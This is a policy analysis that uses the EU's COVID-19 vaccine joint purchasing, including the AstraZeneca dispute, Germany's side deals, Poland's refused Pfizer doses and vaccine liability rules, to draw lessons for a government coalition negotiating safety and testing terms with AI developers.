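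Britain signed its contract with AstraZeneca in August 2020, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines*. The EU signed in the same month, so an earlier signature does not explain the difference in AstraZeneca's case. Money may explain part of it. Britain made down payments of £914 million on its first five contracts, or about £14 per resident, whereas the EU's came to less than €6 per resident. Britain also paid to build up factories at home.

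The American government relied on the Defense Production Act, which gave it powers that no purchasing contract could. It could put a priority rating on an order, which required suppliers to fill that order ahead of others. By December 2020 officials had put such ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The act also allowed the government to stop companies from exporting certain goods.

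The US government's placement of officials inside the plants is a more useful model for AI buyers. The officials could see production problems as they arose instead of relying on what the company chose to report. The government obtained this access through agreements with the manufacturers, which suggests that a supplier may accept outside observers at a sensitive stage of its work if the order is valuable enough. However, the United States was an unusually powerful customer, and it also had those legal powers.

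### The AstraZeneca dispute

AstraZeneca's contract with the EU provided for 300 million doses by the end of June 2021, with an option on 100 million more. The company had promised only its "best reasonable efforts" to deliver them. On 4 December 2020 it told the Commission it would fall short in the first quarter of 2021. It delivered 30 million doses that quarter instead of the 120 million due, and the contract set out no specific remedy.

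The EU first tried to pressure manufacturers through trade rules. From 30 January 2021, companies needed authorisation to export COVID-19 vaccines from the EU, and the authorities could refuse it if a manufacturer had not met its delivery obligations. They blocked one shipment before the scheme ended that December. This threat depended on factories being in the EU, so European governments buying AI from American companies would have no close equivalent.

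On 19 March the Commission opened a formal dispute procedure with AstraZeneca, and it later sued the company in Brussels. It asked for 90 million additional doses by the end of June and, according to DW, the German international broadcaster, a penalty of €10 per missing dose for each day of delay. The company replied that nobody could have foreseen the difficulties of making a new vaccine in a once-in-a-century pandemic. It also argued that its British sites primarily served its contract with the British government, according to the Associated Press' *EU, AstraZeneca reach deal to end vaccine delivery dispute* (2021).

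In an interim order on 18 June, the court found that AstraZeneca had committed a serious breach by choosing not to use Oxford Biomedica, a high-yield British plant named in the EU contract, for EU orders. By putting British orders first, the company had also apparently broken its warranty that it had no conflicting obligations. The court ordered it to deliver 50 million doses in three instalments by 27 September, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose, which capped the total penalty at €500 million, as the European Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021) explains.

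In practice, the order required little of AstraZeneca. The 50 million doses came on top of the 30.2 million from the first quarter, and AstraZeneca had already delivered about 70 million of that 80.2 million total. It had to supply only about 10 million more over more than three months. Both sides claimed victory. AstraZeneca noted that the court had rejected the demand for more deliveries by the end of June, while von der Leyen said the ruling confirmed that the company had failed to meet its commitments, as the Cyprus Mail (2021) reported.

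The Commission and AstraZeneca reached a settlement on 3 September 2021. AstraZeneca committed to delivering the remaining 200 million doses in steps of 60, 75 and 65 million by the end of March 2022, according to the European Commission's *Daily News 03 / 09 / 2021* (2021). The last doses would arrive nine months late. Member states would receive rebates for late doses, up to a cap, but the company would owe nothing for delays it could prove were beyond its reasonable control, as BioPharma-Reporter's *EU and AstraZeneca reach settlement over vaccine delivery* (2021) notes. In return, the Commission dropped its claims for compensation.

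By then the EU needed AstraZeneca much less. Extra deliveries from Pfizer had made up for the shortfalls from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, which had also delivered only a third of its promised doses by the end of June. The Commission declined its option to buy 100 million more AstraZeneca doses. Having other suppliers gave the EU better alternatives to AstraZeneca, and probably did more to end the shortage than the lawsuit did.

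### Limited leverage after signature

The auditors concluded that the Commission had "limited leverage to overcome supply challenges" once it had signed contracts. It could sue a manufacturer or help it solve its problems. The Commission's industrial task force started only in February 2021, eight months after the steering board did, and helped companies find scarce items such as filters and the plastic bags in which they grow vaccine ingredients. The auditors could not tell how much this had increased production. The Commission answers that monthly capacity in the EU rose to around 300 million doses in the second half of 2021, though it concedes that its contribution is hard to measure.

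The European Commission also objects to the comparison with Britain and the United States. The auditors never saw those countries' contracts and relied on public reports by their national audit offices. Belgian law, which governs the EU contracts, offers strong remedies even where a contract doesn't specify them. The Commission argues that a priority clause applies only to particular deliveries, while a warranty protects the buyer more generally. In the AstraZeneca case, the Brussels court held that the company could not use a British priority clause as a defence against the EU, because it had given the EU this warranty.

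The Commission seems to be right on the legal point. But AstraZeneca delivered a quarter of the doses it owed for January to March, and the ruling came in June, too late to do much for a government that had been short of vaccine in February. If a coalition had to sue for its right to test an AI model, the developer could easily release the model before the coalition won. Withholding payment until the testers have had access would probably protect the coalition better than a general promise of cooperation.

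### What the members gained

Pooling gave small countries access to vaccines on the same terms and at the same time as large ones. Sandra Gallina, the Commission's director-general for health, told members of the European Parliament that the joint effort had secured more leverage than any single state could have had, according to Radio Prague International's *European Commission dismisses criticism that it “overslept” on vaccine procurement*. Her claim is easy to believe for Malta or Latvia, but harder to assess for Germany or France, which already had a deal with AstraZeneca when the Commission took over. Britain's priority clauses suggest that a large country could do well alone.

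The members also shared the risk of backing a vaccine that failed. Their contracts covered eight candidate vaccines using four technologies, and five of the vaccines had EU approval by the end of 2021. A small country would have struggled to back so many vaccines on its own. The variety shrank as the EU turned to Pfizer, which had delivered most reliably and whose three contracts eventually accounted for more than half of all doses secured, including options.

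The main drawback of joint purchasing was that the EU vaccinated its population more slowly than Britain and the United States in the first half of 2021, partly because of the missing deliveries. It then caught up somewhat, fully vaccinating 70% of adults by the end of August and 80% by the end of the year. By then, manufacturers had delivered nearly 952 million doses.

Large joint orders were also hard to undo when demand fell. The Commission cut its contract with Valneva, a French manufacturer, from as many as 60 million doses to 1.25 million (European Commission, *Securing access to vaccines*). Neither side could change the Pfizer contract alone, so the Commission had to negotiate a fee for turning firm orders into options (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission secures agreement with BioNTech-Pfizer on the delivery of vaccines*). Poland and Romania later refused some of their doses. AI models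 become outdated faster than most products, so a coalition that commits to several years of purchases may end up paying for a model its members no longer want.

Manufacturers pressed for the immunity from lawsuits that they had in the United States, but the negotiators insisted that EU product liability law still apply, and it does under all 11 contracts. To make this easier to accept, they had member states cover much of the cost of successful claims. This was the EU's only non-negotiable condition. The steering board gave the negotiators no detailed objectives on delivery or priority, and the early contracts were weakest on those points. Members of an AI coalition would therefore do well to agree, before talks begin, on which safety terms they would refuse to sign a contract without.

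## Why members leave a buying coalition, and what holds them

A coalition can credibly refuse a contract that lacks safety terms only if its members don't buy on their own while it negotiates. Members can also defect later, by refusing to take or pay for what the lead buyer ordered for them. During the EU's vaccine purchases, Germany arranged extra doses from companies the Commission was still negotiating with, and Poland and Romania refused doses they were already bound to buy.

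### The rule against separate negotiations

The main defence against side deals was Article 7 of the European Commission's June 2020 vaccine agreement, in which members promised not to negotiate separately. The promise covered only advance purchases of the same vaccine from the manufacturers the Commission was dealing with, so a member could still buy from other companies. The agreement set no penalty for breaking the promise.

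Once the Commission had signed a contract, only a member that had opted out of it could negotiate alone. The opt-out let a government reject one contract without leaving the coalition, and the manufacturer knew before signing how many buyers it had. Governments hardly used the opt-out. Stella Kyriakides (2021), then the EU's health commissioner, told health ministers in a letter of 12 January 2021 that only one member had opted out of any contract so far, and that it had since opted back in.

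### Germany's 30 million extra doses

The German health ministry signed a memorandum of understanding with CureVac on 31 August 2020 for up to 20 million vaccine doses, and a similar one with BioNTech on 8 September for up to 30 million. In December it agreed a term sheet with a third German company, IDT Biologika, for up to 5 million. The German government described these agreements in *COVID-19-Impfstoffbeschaffung von Bund und EU* (Bundesregierung, 2021), its written answer to questions from members of parliament.

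The Commission was still negotiating with BioNTech and CureVac when Germany made its own deals with them, and it did not sign its contracts until November. Germany did not announce its deals when it made them, according to *Germany secured 50mn vaccine doses from CureVac, BioNTech* (2021), a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder. Two days after signing with BioNTech, Germany, which then held the rotating presidency of the EU Council, joined the Commission in asking the other members for more money for the joint fund. The money was meant mainly to speed up the contracts with Moderna and with BioNTech and its partner Pfizer.

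The German government justified the memoranda by pointing to its research funding. It had granted BioNTech about €375 million, CureVac €252 million and IDT €114 million to speed up their work, and expected each company to supply Germany with an appropriate share of its production in return. The health minister, Jens Spahn, also argued that a member could sign its own deal with a manufacturer once the EU had a contract, as long as this did not disrupt EU supplies (Banks, 2021, *European Commission denies Germany breaking ranks on COVID-19 vaccines buying strategy*). Article 7 allowed such deals only for members that had opted out. Germany had not opted out, and it signed with BioNTech ten weeks before the EU did.

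The Commission gave inconsistent accounts of the ban on parallel talks. One spokesman called it a "political commitment" and said the Commission understood Germany's 30 million doses to be part of 100 million extra doses that the EU was seeking anyway. On 8 January 2021 von der Leyen told reporters that the ban was legally binding and that no member could negotiate or hold a contract in parallel, according to The Business Standard's *EU countries cannot negotiate separate vaccine deals*. A spokesman repeatedly declined to comment on whether Germany's deal was legal.

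In her letter four days later, Kyriakides sided with von der Leyen. She wrote that members wanting more doses should tell the Commission and let it negotiate for everyone interested. She warned that deliveries under a side deal would probably overlap with those under the EU contract, and that it might be unclear which contract's liability rules applied to a given dose. She also asked governments for copies of any bilateral deals.

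There appears to be no public evidence that BioNTech diverted doses from other members to Germany. A German official told Reuters that deliveries under the memoranda would begin only after the companies had supplied the EU's orders. In March 2021 the German government still called all three deals pre-contractual declarations of intent (Bundesregierung, *Corona-Impfstoffversorgung als öffentliches Gut*, 2021).

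The Commission does not seem to have taken any action against Germany, possibly in part for legal reasons. The German parliament's research service concluded in *Zur unionsrechtlichen Bewertung der Beschaffung von Impfstoffen durch Mitgliedstaaten* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021) that the BioNTech deal probably went against both the wording and the purpose of Article 7, but it doubted that the article was binding. The EU's emergency regulation called for an agreement between the Commission and the member states, but did not provide for a ban on separate purchases. Health policy belongs mainly to the member states, and the research service did not think the Commission could take that power from them by contract.

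A second possible charge was that Germany had broken its general duty of loyalty to the EU. The research service said this depended on whether the side deal had harmed the joint purchase, for example by delaying deliveries or raising prices, but it had no evidence on that point and reached no conclusion. To punish Germany, the Commission would have had to bring a doubtful case against the EU's largest member, during a vaccine shortage, over doses that Germany had not yet firmly ordered.

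### Hungary's purchases outside the scheme

In early 2021 Hungary ordered 2 million doses of Russia's Sputnik V vaccine and 5 million from the Chinese company Sinopharm on its own. Neither vaccine had EU approval, so Hungary approved both itself. Article 7 did not apply to these purchases because the Commission had no contract with either manufacturer, and Hungary kept receiving vaccines through the EU.

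Such purchases do less damage to a coalition than ones like Germany's. They take nothing from the coalition's suppliers, and they may strengthen its bargaining position by showing that members can buy elsewhere. But they are awkward for a coalition bargaining over safety. If a member buys an untested model from another developer while the coalition insists on testing, the supplier it is negotiating with can fairly question how much the members care about testing.

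### Poland and Romania refuse their doses

The refused doses came under the Commission's largest contract, which it signed with Pfizer and BioNTech in May 2021 and which ran until 2023. By April 2022 Poland had more vaccine than it could use. It invoked a special clause in the contract and announced that it would neither accept nor pay for its roughly 60 million remaining doses, according to Notes from Poland (2026), an English-language news site. Poland argued that infections had fallen and that the arrival of refugees from Ukraine had strained its budget. Romania later refused its doses too.

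Pfizer sued Poland and Romania in Brussels in 2023. On 1 April 2026 the court held that neither the drop in infections nor the war justified cancelling or changing the contract. Poland had also argued that Pfizer might have abused its market position, but the court found that it had not proved any abuse. The court ordered Poland to accept its doses and pay about €1.3 billion, and Romania to accept its own and pay €600 million. Poland's bill covers about 64 million doses, or roughly €20 each, and the country also faces some €39 million in legal costs, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland appeals Brussels ruling in Pfizer vaccine dispute* (2026).

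Poland has appealed and asked the court to suspend the judgment in the meantime. Without waiting for a decision, Pfizer had the funds of Poland's air navigation agency seized at the end of June, but the agency objected that it was not a party to the dispute, and the Brussels court sided with it on 12 November, according to Puls Biznesu's *Belgijski sąd stanął po stronie PAŻP* (2026). Interia Biznes' *Kolejna odsłona sporu z Pfizerem. Komornik doręczył wyrok sądu* (2026) reports that a bailiff had served that ruling on Pfizer by 24 November, but Pfizer had not yet complied. Rzeczpospolita's *Batalia Pfizera z Polską o 64 mln szczepionek trwa. Jak wygląda sytuacja?* (2026) notes that the request to suspend the main judgment was still pending in mid-November and that the appeal could take years.

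Other governments had the same problem but kept to the contract. Germany at one point held 116 million unused doses and still had to take nearly 111 million more, worth about €2.5 billion. It pressed for looser EU contracts, according to *116 Millionen Dosen Corona-Impfstoff auf Lager*. In May 2023, more than a year after Poland's refusal, the Commission renegotiated with Pfizer and cut the remaining commitment by about a third, according to CHEManager (2023).

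Each member owed the money only for its own doses, so the refusals directly hurt Pfizer but not the other members. Those members may still get worse terms later, because a supplier that has spent years in court over a joint order will probably ask for more money up front next time, or give less in return for the same promise to buy.

### When a side deal pays

Suppose ten governments ask an AI developer for a testing arrangement worth €5 million to each. The developer offers one member early access to its next model, worth €3 million, if it drops the demand and signs alone. If the coalition gets its testing anyway, the member that left can free-ride on the testing.

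| If the member leaves | It would get by staying (€m) | It gets by leaving (€m) | The other nine lose (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coalition still gets testing | 5 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 0 |
| The coalition fails, as it would have anyway | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| The coalition fails because the member left | 5 | 3 | 9 × 5 = 45 |

A member gains by leaving unless its departure causes the deal to fail. If the chance of that is *p*, the member gains an average of 3 − 5*p* million euros by leaving, so it should leave whenever *p* is below 60%. At 30%, its expected gain is €1.5 million, while the other nine members lose an expected €13.5 million between them. More generally, a side deal worth *d* is tempting when *d* is greater than *p* × *t*, where *t* is the value of the shared term to that member.

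The EU was likely to get its BioNTech contract whatever Germany did, and the memorandum offered Germany up to 30 million more doses. Germany may have seen its choice this way, but if several large members had reasoned the same way, the Commission would have had much less to bargain with.

A government that refuses delivery saves the price at once and may have to pay it years later, if it loses in court. In Poland, four years passed between the refusal and the judgment, and by then a different party was in power. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, blamed his predecessors for the bill.

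### Remedies and their limits

An exclusivity clause deters members from leaving only if somebody will enforce it. Article 7 was a promise among governments, and the body that would have had to enforce it depended on those governments' money and cooperation. Putting the obligation on the supplier might work better. The supplier would promise not to make separate offers to members during the talks, and after signature the coalition could withhold part of the payment if it found a breach, rather than having to take one of its own members to court.

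Exclusivity can also keep members out of a larger coalition. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* recounts that EU officials at first advised governments against joining COVAX, the global vaccine-buying scheme, partly because they thought it might conflict with the EU's exclusivity clause. The EU joined in September 2020. Side deals by its own members also hurt COVAX. The head of the World Health Organization complained that wealthy countries kept seeking bilateral deals "without stopping to ask whether this was undermining COVAX", according to Health Policy Watch. A government in both a European and a G7 scheme for AI could easily run into the same conflict.

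Under a most-favoured-customer clause, the supplier must give the coalition any better terms it gives anyone else. In the example above, the developer could no longer offer early access to one member without offering it to all ten, so the offer would no longer reward leaving. The clause works best for prices, which are easy to compare. A developer could call early access a research partnership and claim that the clause doesn't cover it, and the coalition would need a right to inspect the developer's other contracts to check. The clause can also make a supplier bargain harder, because a concession to one buyer may have to be extended to the whole coalition. American developers would almost certainly want an exception for their own government.

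Shared allocation reduces the wish to leave by letting a member that wants more get it inside the coalition. This worked quite well for vaccines. By January 2021 the German government expected 64 million doses from the first BioNTech contract and 50 million from Moderna's. Germany has about 19% of the EU's population, so this was roughly 28 million doses more than its proportional share, presumably because other members had taken less than theirs. Germany got nearly as many extra doses through the EU process as its memorandum with BioNTech had promised. But shared allocation cannot satisfy a member that wants to be served first, because only one member can be first.

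Penalties held the members to their orders much better than to Article 7. Pfizer had a signed contract, a court named in advance and a strong reason to sue, while the members that might have objected to Germany's memorandum had none of these. Even so, Pfizer has not been paid after more than three years of litigation. A coalition can penalise a member faster by withdrawing benefits than by imposing a fine. It could stop sending test reports to a member that breaks ranks, or move it to the back of the queue when computing power runs short. Rediker's proposal to tie subsidised computing to continued contributions works the same way.

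Flexible volumes make later refusals less likely. Janusz Cieszyński, a former Polish deputy health minister, complained that members had to buy all the doses or "be left with nothing". A contract could instead let members cut their orders each year for a fee fixed in advance, or pass unwanted orders to one another. This would weaken the coalition's leverage somewhat, since a supplier will concede less for an order that may shrink. For AI, members could commit to a total sum but not to a particular model. The developer could still count on the revenue, and no ministry would have to keep paying for an outdated model.

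### Side deals that already exist in AI

An AI coalition would start with side deals already in place. Besides OpenAI's Stargate deals and Anthropic's offer of Mythos, there are Britain's 2025 memoranda of understanding with both companies. A ban modelled on Article 7 would not affect these, because Article 7 covers only new procedures. Members would have to decide whether to suspend their existing agreements, fold them into the joint contract or leave them unchanged. Governments with good bilateral access would probably insist on keeping it, and they are the members whose absence a developer would notice most.

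Early access is also easy for a developer to offer. It has to finish the model anyway, and letting one more government in a few weeks early may take little more than staff time and some computing power. Those weeks could be very valuable to the government, for example if its security agencies can use the new model to find flaws in national systems before attackers do. Much of that value comes from being ahead of others, which gives each member a reason to accept early access before the rest do.

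In the earlier example of a €30 million testing arrangement, four of the ten governments were enough to make the threat work, so the developer has to win over seven. If it spends €3 million on each, it pays €21 million and avoids the larger cost. The seventh government might realise that its departure would end the threat and hold out for a little more than the €5 million that testing is worth to it, but that would raise the total to only about €23 million.

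Secret offers make the developer's task easier, because each government then assumes that the others are holding firm and that its own departure will not matter. Germany's memoranda stayed out of public view for about four months. A coalition could require members to report any approach from the supplier within days, so that the others can respond before the group falls below the number it needs. It could also agree that the joint contract takes effect only if a named set of large members signs. Each of them would then know that leaving would end the deal. This raises *p* to nearly 100% and makes most side deals unattractive. The drawback is that any one of those governments can hold up the contract until it gets what it wants.

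## Who pays when the product causes harm

Vaccine makers wanted protection from injury lawsuits before they would sign with the EU, and AI developers may ask a coalition for similar protection. Liability determines whom an injured person can sue and for what. Under an indemnification clause, one party to a contract promises to cover damages and legal costs that the other owes to outsiders, so the party held liable may not be the one that ends up paying.

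Suppose a government has indemnified a vaccine maker, and a court orders the maker to pay a patient €200,000. The patient had to prove the same things as without the indemnity, but the government reimburses the maker with taxpayers' money. If the maker had immunity instead, the patient would have had no right to sue it. A government can promise an indemnity in a contract, but it generally needs a law to grant immunity.

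### A vaccine injury claim under the EU contracts

The Product Liability Directive, an EU law from 1985, makes producers liable for damage caused by a defect in their product, even if they were not negligent. The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A producer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is an important defence for the maker of a new vaccine.

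If a claim against a vaccine maker succeeds, the member state that administered the vaccine covers the compensation and the maker's legal costs, according to the European Court of Auditors. The state does not have to pay if the harm resulted from the maker's wilful misconduct, gross negligence or failure to follow EU good manufacturing practice. It may therefore have to pay for harm caused by the maker's ordinary negligence, as long as the maker followed those manufacturing rules.

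The AstraZeneca contract, in the copy hosted by Transparency International Global Health (2021), requires that the member state be told promptly of any claim, including its nature and basis. A government that will have to pay needs to know about a lawsuit while there is still time to contest it.

Liability was an obstacle in talks with several COVID-19 vaccine companies. They feared higher legal costs because they were developing the vaccines much faster than normal, according to the World Economic Forum's *COVID-19* (2020). AstraZeneca got only partial cover, under which governments would share compensation costs only if unexpected side effects emerged after the vaccine's approval.

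Eleven member states had "no-fault" schemes, which compensate people for vaccine side effects without a lawsuit. The auditors report that claimants don't have to prove that the vaccine caused their injury, but give up the right to sue the company if they accept the money.

The EU's Covid vaccine negotiators probably had little choice but to insist that the product liability directive still apply. In July 2024, the EU's General Court held that no contract clause can limit or exclude a producer's liability to an injured person under the directive, but that the directive does not prevent a third party from reimbursing the producer (Proto Thema, *EU Commission's response to the European Court on Covid vaccine transparency*, 2024). The Commission could not have signed away patients' rights without a change in EU law, so it could negotiate only over who would bear the cost.

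The indemnity reduced vaccine makers' financial exposure but did not relax the rules for approving vaccines. The European Commission (2020) told the European Parliament that companies still had to demonstrate safety and efficacy, and that the European Medicines Agency would assess every vaccine independently.

### Immunity in the United States

The United States gave vaccine makers the immunity that the EU refused. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, the health secretary can declare an emergency and protect companies from nearly all claims over the products used to fight it. The secretary did so for COVID-19 in March 2020, and later extensions run to the end of 2029. The protection also covers distributors and the people who give the injections.

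The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. A claimant must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, in a federal court in Washington, D.C. Gross negligence is not enough, whereas under the EU contracts a grossly negligent maker would have to pay the damages itself.

Injured Americans can apply to a federal compensation programme instead, usually within a year of vaccination. It pays medical costs and part of lost income but nothing for pain and suffering. By 2025 it had received more than 13,000 COVID-19 claims and paid only a few dozen.

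Indemnity and immunity can have similar results for a maker, which rarely pays damages under either, but they differ much more for the patient. Under Europe's indemnity system, a patient can sue the maker and perhaps obtain documents about the product, which an American patient usually can't do under immunity. A coalition that wants to learn how an AI system failed has reason to prefer indemnity, since a lawsuit might produce similar documents.

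### Who answers for vaccine injuries in Germany

German courts have spent years deciding whom an injured person should sue. On 30 November 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that patients harmed by a vaccinating doctor's error must bring their claims against the federal government. The ruling concerns vaccinations under a federal regulation of 30 August 2021, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *BGH-Urteil* (2026).

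Euronews' *German court says federal government liable for Covid vaccine injury claims* (2026) reports that the claimant received his third vaccine dose from his family doctor in January 2022 and later had a stroke. He says the doctor did not tell him enough about the risks. He is seeking a pension and compensation, including more than €83,000 in damages and at least €150,000 for pain and suffering.

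Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) ruled on 9 October 2025 that doctors who gave COVID-19 vaccinations up to 7 April 2023 were exercising a public office, as Eibl and Schulenburg, two lawyers at a regional medical chamber, explain. Under the German constitution, the state is generally liable for errors made by anyone exercising a public office, even a private person. The court confirmed on 15 January 2026 that this rules out a claim against the doctor personally (Bundesgerichtshof, 2026).

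That left open which level of government was responsible. The federal government argued that it was up to Germany's 16 states, the Länder, to carry out the regulation, and two courts in Stuttgart agreed. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed, reasoning that the federal health ministry's regulation had given doctors the task directly, so no state authority needed to entrust them with it again.

The claimant has not won yet, because the Stuttgart appeal court must still decide whether the doctor made an error and whether it caused the injury. But other claimants now know whom to sue. The man's lawyer said that people previously had in effect needed to file three lawsuits, against the doctor, the state and the federal government.

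The ruling does not cover defects in the vaccine itself, for which people can still sue the maker. In March 2026 the same court revived a claim against AstraZeneca by a woman who had lost the hearing in one ear, because the lower court had set too strict a test for making the company disclose information (osna.fm, *German Supreme Court Overturns Vaccine Damage Ruling*). In August 2025 a Munich court had required that the vaccine be the more likely cause of the harm (OLG München, *Mögliche Ansprüche wegen Impfschaden nach dem AMG (hier verneint)*, 2025). Now a plausible suspicion is enough, and a court in Hamm has since reopened a claim against BioNTech on that basis (Brussels Signal, 2026).

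According to the Ärztekammer des Saarlandes, another medical chamber, Germany also compensates people injured by COVID-19 vaccination through a statutory scheme run by state pension offices. German taxpayers may pay whichever route a claimant takes, because the EU contract would normally require Germany to reimburse AstraZeneca if the woman wins her case.

An AI coalition could avoid much of the confusion over liability by deciding in advance which body is responsible for which harm. The EU's vaccine contracts assign each claim to the country that gave the injection. That rule would be harder to apply to a model that several governments share, because a single faulty update could cause harm in all their countries at once. Members might need a joint fund to which each contributes a fixed share.

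### EU product liability for software

The EU has replaced the 1985 product liability directive with Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers disagreed about whether the old directive covered software, but the new one expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it through the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

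An injured person can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The new directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows the defect or link is likely. As before, no contract can exclude liability to the injured person.

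It is uncertain how far the directive applies to chatbots, because it does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong medical advice is also just information. The injured person would answer that the software producing the advice was defective. That argument seems at least as strong, but no court appears to have settled the point.

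Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a ministry that loses money because of a faulty model has to rely on its contract and national law. People whom an agency wrongly denies benefits usually can't claim under the directive either, because their loss is purely financial. A ministry can itself become liable if it substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and puts it into service, because it then takes on a manufacturer's responsibilities.

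The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have filled some of these gaps for claims based on fault. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault still depend on each member state's law, so a coalition's contract cannot count on one common rule.

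### What AI suppliers accept now

AI companies' standard contracts put most of the risk on the customer. As of 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms generally capped liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. They also excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. For individual consumers, the cap could be as low as $100, although consumer law may override it.

A liability cap tied to fees gives a government little protection when the supplier offers steep discounts. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their services to US federal agencies for $1 for a year. If the usual fee-based cap applied to such a deal, an agency could recover only about a dollar.

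Copyright is the main exception. Between September 2023 and January 2024, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began to offer business customers some protection against claims that a model's output infringed copyright. The protection typically lapses if the customer switches off safety filters, alters the output, or should have known that the output was infringing. These promises suggest that developers will accept a risk when customers consider it a serious obstacle to buying. They also show that suppliers are used to making protection depend on the customer's conduct.

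In return, customers typically indemnify the developer under the standard business terms against claims arising from their own data, their applications or any use that breaks the rules. Governments can't always agree to this. The Anti-Deficiency Act prevents American federal agencies from promising to pay unlimited future sums that Congress has not approved, and federal purchasing rules make such clauses unenforceable when they appear in a supplier's standard terms. Other countries have their own budget rules, so a coalition would need to settle early whether every member can lawfully sign an indemnity, and up to what amount.

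### Dividing a €500 million loss

Suppose ten governments use a model in their hospitals, and a faulty update leads to €500 million in compensation claims from patients. The contract could divide the cost in three ways.

If the supplier bears all losses, it pays the full €500 million. If the coalition indemnifies it above a €50 million cap, the supplier pays €50 million and the governments pay €450 million, or €45 million each if they share equally. Under a conditional indemnity, the governments pay that €450 million only if the supplier has carried out agreed safety duties; otherwise the supplier pays the full €500 million.

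If the patients sue the hospitals, the capped indemnity splits the loss in the same way as a standard contract with a €50 million cap. The hospitals would pay €500 million and recover only €50 million from the supplier. But if the patients sue the developer under the new directive, the cap does not limit their claims, and the developer pays €500 million unless somebody has promised to reimburse it.

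The choice also affects how careful the supplier is. Suppose a safety programme costs the supplier €4 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. The programme is worth having because it prevents an average of €5 million in losses a year (1% of €500 million).

| Who bears the loss | Supplier's yearly cost with the programme (€m) | Supplier's yearly cost without it (€m) | Supplier's cheaper choice | Coalition's expected yearly cost (€m) |
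|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier bears all | 4 + 5 = 9 | 10 | Run it | 0 |
| Coalition pays above €50 million | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 1 | Skip it | 9 |
| Coalition pays above €50 million only if the programme runs | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 10 | Run it | 4.5 |

Unconditional cover has the highest combined expected cost, at €10 million a year instead of €9 million. The coalition pays most of the losses and also gets a less safe model.

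If the supplier had to pay for all harm, it would raise its price to reflect the risk, or might refuse to sell for hospital use at all. A smaller developer might also go bankrupt after an accident, leaving victims or customers to bear the losses. Conditional cover costs the coalition an expected €4.5 million a year, and in exchange the supplier has a strong reason to run the programme.

A supplier has a stronger reason to run the programme under conditional cover than under full liability. A supplier that bears every loss will spend up to €5 million a year on the programme, because the programme saves it that much. With conditional cover it will spend up to €9.5 million, because it would also lose the indemnity if it skipped the programme. A coalition could use the difference to ask for duties that do little about this particular accident but have wider benefits, such as access for outside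 testers.

### Whether cover makes suppliers careless

The middle row of the table describes what economists call moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care when someone else pays for their accidents. Vaccine makers had other reasons to be careful, above all the need for regulatory approval. EU law requires no equivalent approval before a general-purpose AI model is released, although it imposes safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. An unconditional indemnity would therefore weaken an AI developer's incentive to be careful more than it weakened a vaccine maker's.

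Governments could attach conditions to an indemnity, as the EU did in its vaccine contracts. The exception for manufacturing failures in those contracts worked because good manufacturing practice is a detailed standard that inspectors already check. "Reasonable care" in AI development would be much harder to apply after an accident. The conditions would have to be duties that testers can verify, such as giving them a model a fixed number of weeks before release or fixing a serious flaw before deployment.

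American nuclear policy offers another way to limit moral hazard. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US Department of Energy indemnifies the contractors that run its nuclear sites, even for gross negligence. In 1988 Congress kept that cover but added fines for contractors that break the department's nuclear safety rules. A contractor can therefore lose money for unsafe conduct before anybody is hurt, and victims do not have to wait for compensation while the parties dispute whether the indemnity still applies. A coalition buying AI could similarly withhold part of a supplier's payment for each safety breach.

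Conditional cover also depends on the coalition finding out about breaches. Let *q* be the chance that, after an accident, the coalition can prove the supplier skipped the safety programme. The supplier's expected yearly cost without the programme is then 2% × (50 + 450*q*), or 1 + 9*q* million euros. Running the programme costs it €4.5 million, so it will run the programme only if *q* is above about 39%. If the coalition has no right to inspect records, a supplier may reasonably bet that nobody will find out. Incident reports would help, but a supplier has less reason to report an accident honestly if the report could cost it €450 million in cover.

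Suppliers will resist conditions that cancel all cover for a minor breach. A developer that files one report a week late should not lose €450 million, especially if the delay had nothing to do with the accident. The contract could cancel cover only for breaches that contributed to the harm, but the coalition would have to prove that they did, which is difficult with a model whose behaviour even its developer can't fully explain. A compromise would reduce cover in steps according to how serious the breach was, and require the developer to prove that the breach did not contribute to the harm.

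If the coalition's governments promise to pay for a model's accidents, they will lose money whenever a court finds it defective. They would want to examine the model more closely before buying it, but they might also be slower to admit that it had hurt someone. Separating the officials who investigate accidents from those who defend against claims would reduce this conflict of interest.

None of these contracts would do much to deter a company from risking a catastrophe. A €500 million loss is a few percent of what Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026, but a €500 billion loss would probably exceed what any AI developer could pay. Beyond what a company can pay, neither more liability nor losing an indemnity makes any difference to it. For such risks, a coalition has to rely on duties it can enforce before an accident happens.

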